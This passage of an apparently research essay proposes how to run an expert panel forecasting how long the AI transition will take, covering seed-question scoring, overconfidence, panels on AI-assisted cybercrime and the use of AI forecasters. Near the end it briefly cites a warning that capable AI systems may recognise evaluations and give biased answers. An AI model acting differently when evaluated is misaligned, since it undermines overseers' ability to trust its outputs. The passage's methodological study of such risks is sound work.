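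Transition length may be an easier subject than extinction, because data on AI's contribution to research bear on it more directly. Organisers could repeat the interviews with a different final question, such as whether superintelligence will follow the automated coder within two years. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. Panel members should then rate the questions themselves, because in the study, even colleagues who knew the experts' views well were poor at predicting which questions the experts would value.

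The best questions from such interviews may not work as seeds, because most are yes-or-no questions and the classical model normally scores percentiles for quantities. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types. Organisers could keep the yes-or-no questions on a separate list and ask each expert to record in advance how each answer would change their forecast of the transition. Once the answers are known, organisers could check whether the experts revise their forecasts as they said they would.

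### Seeds that move together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the seeds are independent. Suppose four benchmark scores will all be high if a new training method works and all be low if it doesn't. The method has a 40% chance of working under the fast view and a 20% chance under the slow view. If all four scores are high, the odds of the fast view against the slow view rise from 1:10 to 1:5, as they would after a single seed. Someone who treated the scores as independent would get 1.6:1 and wrongly conclude that the fast view is now more likely.

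Real seeds are usually related less closely. If the errors on *N* seeds all vary by the same amount and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent errors:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With 15 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of seeds is 2.9. Doubling the seeds to 30 raises it only to 3.1, while keeping 15 seeds and lowering the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 6.3. Organisers therefore gain much more from varying the seeds than from adding more of the same kind.

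This formula applies to an expert's average error, which shows whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The calibration score is less sensitive to correlation. At a correlation of 0.25, the formula never gives more than four effective seeds, while Calleo's limit for calibration was about 15.

Past data can help organisers choose seed questions whose answers depend on different causes. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability, and the three that sped up with reasoning models rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. It also had less data from before the reasoning models, so a change would have been harder to detect. Asking a panel about both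 WeirdML and time horizons would probably give more independent evidence than asking about two mathematics benchmarks.

Nobody knows exactly how next year's results will be related to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the same problem as unsolved for its own questions. Organisers can get a rough idea by asking experts conditional questions before the results arrive. If an expert would double their revenue forecast after learning that time horizons were twice as long as expected, that expert considers the two closely linked.

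A reasonable set of 15 seed questions might contain four about unpublished measurements, four about near-term results, three about past intervals, three about research inputs and one about adoption. No more than two or three should depend heavily on the same kind of training.

### Catching overconfidence

Seed questions are much better for detecting overconfidence than for choosing between forecasts of a fast and a slow transition. Suppose an overconfident expert's 90% ranges miss the truth 40% of the time instead of 10%, and the organisers flag anyone with five or more misses on 15 independent seed questions. They would flag the overconfident expert 78% of the time and a calibrated one 1.3% of the time. With ten questions and a threshold of four misses, they would flag the overconfident expert 62% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms.

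Correlated seed questions make false alarms more common, but organisers can compare experts who answered the same questions. If nearly everyone misses the same five seeds, the cause is probably a surprise that affected the whole field. If one person has seven misses and the others have two each, that person's ranges are probably too narrow.

Finding overconfidence can matter a great deal for forecasts of the transition, even if it doesn't show which side is right. Take the two camps from the earlier example, with medians of 6 months and 12 years. Suppose both camps' 90% ranges on the seed questions contain the truth only 60% of the time. If their transition forecasts are as overconfident as their seed answers, their ranges for the transition should be about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale.

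| | Stated 90% range | Widened 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fast camp | 2 to 18 months | 3 weeks to 4.3 years |
| Slow camp | 4 to 36 years | 1.4 to 103 years |

The two camps' ranges overlap only after they are widened. Widening raises the fast camp's probability of a transition longer than 2.4 years from 1% to 11%, and the slow camp's probability of a shorter one by the same amount. The correction would be too large if experts are already more cautious about the transition than about next year's benchmarks, and too small if they are even more overconfident about events they have never seen.

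## How a panel on transition length could be run

Nobody appears to have run a panel that scores experts on seed questions and then asks them how long the AI transition will take. The non-profit SaferAI led the closest precedents, two studies of AI-assisted cybercrime. Both used the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again.

### Two panels on AI and cybercrime

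Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop malware successfully with AI's help. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then saw five hacking problems of increasing difficulty from the benchmark Cybench, and assumed for each that it was the hardest one the AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per problem, including five for discussion.

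Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven finished. The organisers then dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. Participants weren't sure how well the victim would be defended, how long the criminals would have, or whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimates because the problems came in order of difficulty.

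The experts worked in two separate groups, which moved further apart as they talked. These are their estimates for the fourth problem.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought that criminals with limited skills would gain a lot from such an AI, while Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than isolated puzzles. Five people are too few to prove anything about group discussion, but an organiser who had run only one of these groups would have published a narrow range and missed the main disagreement.

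*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The full model called for 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the extremes. Two rounds take weeks or months, so the organisers left out quantities that AI could hardly increase.

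Some experts still made basic errors. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The length of a transition has no upper limit either, so organisers should expect wide disagreement about it.

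Both studies gave their experts equal weight. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This shows which experts allowed for being in a minority, but the minority could still have been right.

An earlier project to model the risks of transformative AI began by exploring what people meant by AI-related terms, because a forecast is of little use if each expert has a different milestone in mind. Its organisers had people sort cards with the terms into groups and explain their choices. They first tried the exercise among themselves, then planned to use it with outside experts.

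### What is tried and what is new

The design below has nine steps. Other organisers have tried something similar to each one, but not in this combination. Everything in the right-hand column is a proposal.

| Step | Closest precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix two observable milestones | Metaculus question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Date both milestones with repeated blind tests |
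| 2. Ask for the chance that the higher one is never reached | LEAP's question about AGI before 2100 | Ask this about an interval |
| 3. Separate out deliberate slowdowns | AI Futures Project forecasts that assume none | Ask for the length with and without this assumption |
| 4. Use a logarithmic scale | Studies with the classical model | Use it for transition length |
| 5. Recruit opposed camps | 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk | Mix the camps in every discussion group |
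| 6. Handle company staff separately | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data | Record forecasts before and after a confidential briefing |
| 7. Score seed questions | Nuclear, volcano and disease panels | Use seeds about AI progress |
| 8. Publish several results | Equal and performance weights in the joint US-European study | Add results for each camp |
| 9. Repeat on fixed dates | Montserrat and LEAP | Add extra rounds after events listed in advance |

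### Wording the target question

An independent evaluator could keep a secret set of month-long AI research projects to test for the lower milestone. The transition would start when an AI system working alone first did at least half of them as well as a typical researcher at a leading company. It would end when a system beat the best available specialists on at least 90% of a secret set of tasks from 20 non-physical professions. Judges would compare the work without knowing who or what had produced it. The test results would set both dates, so nobody would have to wait for a panel to agree that a milestone had passed.

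However, a test can be a poor substitute for what governments care about. An AI might pass the research test and still be unable to run a research programme. Specialists may also struggle to judge work far better than their own, so the higher milestone only requires an AI to beat the best specialists. The evaluator would have to test every new leading system promptly, since yearly tests can't measure a six-month transition. The rules should also specify whether a system counts from its public release or from its first use inside the company.

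Experts would next give the chance that AI never reaches the higher milestone, and then estimate the length assuming it does. Without the separate question, some experts would include this possibility in their 95th percentile and others would ignore it. Suppose an expert answers "1 year, 4 years, 16 years" and gives a 20% chance of never. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the overall median is about 5.2 years instead of 4. Nobody can observe "never", so the organisers need a cutoff, such as 50 years after the lower milestone.

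The wording about slowdowns needs even more care. To keep predictions about policy out of the answer, the organisers should ask how long the transition would take if nobody deliberately slowed it. This differs from asking how long it will take if nobody ends up slowing it, because short transitions leave less time to intervene. Suppose half of all possible transitions would take one year without interference and half would take ten, and governments slow 60% of the long ones but only 10% of the short ones. Then 69% of the transitions that nobody slows are short, although only 50% of all transitions would be short without interference.

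*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same distinction between conditional and causal forecasts. A government that wants to know how much time it would have if it did nothing needs the causal figure, which is 50% in this example. But events can test this forecast only if no slowdown happens, so the experts should also estimate the chance of a slowdown and how long the transition will take, allowing for slowdowns.

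Experts would mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, and then the median, on a logarithmic scale from one month to 30 years, where equal distances mean equal ratios. IDEA lets experts choose their own confidence level, which is supposed to reduce bias, but the classical model requires the same percentiles from everyone. Converting ranges given at other confidence levels is awkward. Suppose an expert is 50% sure that the length is between 1 and 9 years, with a median of 3. Stretching this to a 90% range on an ordinary scale puts the lower end below zero. On a logarithmic scale, the range becomes about two and a half months to 44 years, which is possible but may be much wider than the expert meant.

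A logarithmic scale could also influence the answers, because the first year takes up about 42% of it and experts might give that year more probability as a result. As a check, the organisers should ask separately for the chance of a transition under one year. An expert whose 5th percentile is one year should say 5%. If the expert says 20%, a facilitator can point out the mismatch and ask which figure to change.

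### Choosing the experts

A panel of 24 could have eight people who expect a fast transition, eight who expect a slow one, and eight in between. It should include economists and specialists in chips and energy as well as AI researchers and superforecasters. The organisers would ask candidates for a rough median before inviting them, group them by their answers, and keep those groups fixed afterwards. At the completion rates of the two cybercrime studies, they would have to approach about 70 to 115 people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 experts that people who know both AI and another relevant field well are especially scarce.

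Choosing equal numbers from each camp ensures that every serious argument is heard, but it can make a fringe view look common. If only one specialist in fifty expects a transition of under a year, giving that view a third of the seats greatly overrepresents it. The organisers should therefore state that a camp's share of the panel is not evidence that it is right. Each discussion group should include all three camps, so that the groups don't diverge as they did in the malware study.

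### Company staff and confidential evidence

People at AI companies may have the best evidence on how fast AI is improving, but those who own shares have a financial stake in what the panel reports. It is hard to guess which way this would bias them, because a forecast of a fast transition might attract investors but might also lead to stricter regulation. Excluding all company staff could also bias the panel, because company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while Todd found that almost everyone else underestimated the pace of progress.

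Staff at AI companies could answer every question alongside the 24 panel members and declare their financial interests. The organisers would publish the staff forecasts separately and leave them out of the main results. The same rule should apply to outsiders with large investments in AI. Staff could also explain their data to the panel, as resource experts do in earthquake hazard studies.

Eight panel members without such interests could then sign confidentiality agreements. They would record their forecasts, receive a briefing on the companies' internal evidence, and forecast again. The organisers would publish both sets of forecasts but not the evidence. If the median forecast fell from four years to two, outsiders would learn that the unpublished evidence pointed to a faster transition.

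Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants had similar ideas about sharing information. Trusted technical bodies would see more detail than the public, and those who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it would have legal protection. Participants also wanted a neutral organisation to handle the information, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

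The main weakness of a confidential briefing is that companies choose what to show. If they present only their most impressive results, all eight members may shift their estimates in the same direction for a bad reason. The organisers should ask every company for the same list of measurements and publish which ones each company refused to provide. They should also take no money from the companies. The workshop report similarly says that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it.

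### From scores to published results

Each panel member would answer about 15 seed questions, chosen so that the answers don't all depend on the same cause. Including the questions about the transition, each member would give 56 numbers in the first round, compared with 200 for the full ransomware model. The organisers would publish the scoring rule before anyone knew the answers. They would use no cutoff, because in Calleo's simulations a cutoff removed most of the benefit of performance weights. Scoring can identify experts whose ranges are much too narrow, but accuracy over six months may reveal little about who is right about the next ten years, so the scores shouldn't decide the result on their own.

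The organisers would then publish an equal-weight result, a performance-weight result and a separate result for each camp, so that readers could see how far the experts disagree and how much the scoring matters. In the earlier example of a simpler panel with only two camps, the fast camp gave an 85% chance of a transition under one year and the slow camp gave almost no chance. With equal weights, the combined chance is 42.5%. If the slow camp receives 70% of the weight based on its answers to the seed questions, the combined chance falls to about 26%.

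The organisers should name the main result in advance, to discourage politicians and journalists from quoting whichever number suits them. For the first few rounds, it is safer to weight the experts equally, because one set of 15 seed questions can't reliably rank experts of similar skill. The main figure should be the probability that the transition takes less than a year, since the median can move by years when one expert switches between predicting a short transition and a long one.

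Numbers also make mistakes easier to find later. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction with a word like "significantly" is harder to prove wrong than a prediction that damage will rise tenfold.

The panel would meet every six months, with as many of the same people as possible. Fixed dates prevent the organisers from choosing a moment that suits them. Each round would add new seed questions, and after three rounds each expert would have answered 45 of them. But a six-month schedule could be much too slow, because if the transition takes eight months, the panel may meet only once during it.

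Participants in the workshop generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates to risk models, and that scheduled updates alone were not enough. The organisers could keep a schedule and also list events that call for an extra round, such as a system passing the lower milestone or an evaluator reporting that AI progress has doubled in speed. Experts would answer only the target questions in an extra round, which could take days instead of months.

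### AI systems as panel members

AI forecasters could make these extra rounds much cheaper. On questions that resolve within months, they are now about as accurate as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 was 12 points behind the professionals.

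The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports or climate data, and that the AI systems may be copying prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in this dispute. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a superforecaster, writes that AI is close to competing with the best people, though a year earlier he thought it couldn't. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest on the other side.

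Neither result tests forecasts over several years. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament all had answers by May. The target question is also conditional on nobody slowing AI development, and Alexander reports that the AI systems of about a year ago did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing newer systems on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect.

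Forecasters are also weak on AI progress itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. If AI and human forecasters make the same mistake, adding AI systems to the panel will make the result look better supported without making it more accurate.

Two studies have used AI systems as stand-ins for an expert panel. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. For some quantities, Claude also expected a system that could solve harder problems to help less,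 which makes no sense because that system could also solve the easier ones.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the approach more thoroughly, mostly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They asked these models to predict other AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, much smaller than the error from guessing the average of the other systems. But the models' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. A panel would need to score the models on the same percentiles as everyone else.

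They then used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of Group A, one of the two human groups, by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by 17. On the ransomware questions, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attacks at high levels of AI ability. Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities had been too low. An organiser could therefore change a forecast substantially just by choosing a different model.

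The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, which is closer to a long-range forecast of AI. For 2050 with high warming, both models' medians were about half the human experts'. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Giving one model five expert roles does little to represent this uncertainty, because the roles are much more like one expert than five. On the ransomware questions, answers from different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after the roles received a summary of the group's answers. Answers from different models still differed by 4.4 points.

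Asking AI how fast AI will improve is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are being used for an evaluation and give biased answers. Officials may trust an AI's forecast less than a person's, even if the two are equally accurate. The companies that made the models would also have a stake in a transition panel's result.

For these reasons, AI systems should not replace any of the 24 experts. The organisers could run several models from different companies, score them on seed questions whose answers are not yet public, and report their forecasts separately. The models would be most useful before the panel meets, for testing the wording of questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, most of their simulated experts misread a question about the size of ransom payments, and the written reasoning showed that the wording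 was ambiguous. Rewording the question and running it again removed most of the gap between the simulated and human experts' answers. Testing a question on a model takes little time, while nine human experts might need weeks to answer it again.

AI systems could also track new evidence between rounds. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements from after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. If a model's forecast of the transition shifted similarly, the organisers could call an extra round in which the human experts would judge the new evidence for themselves.
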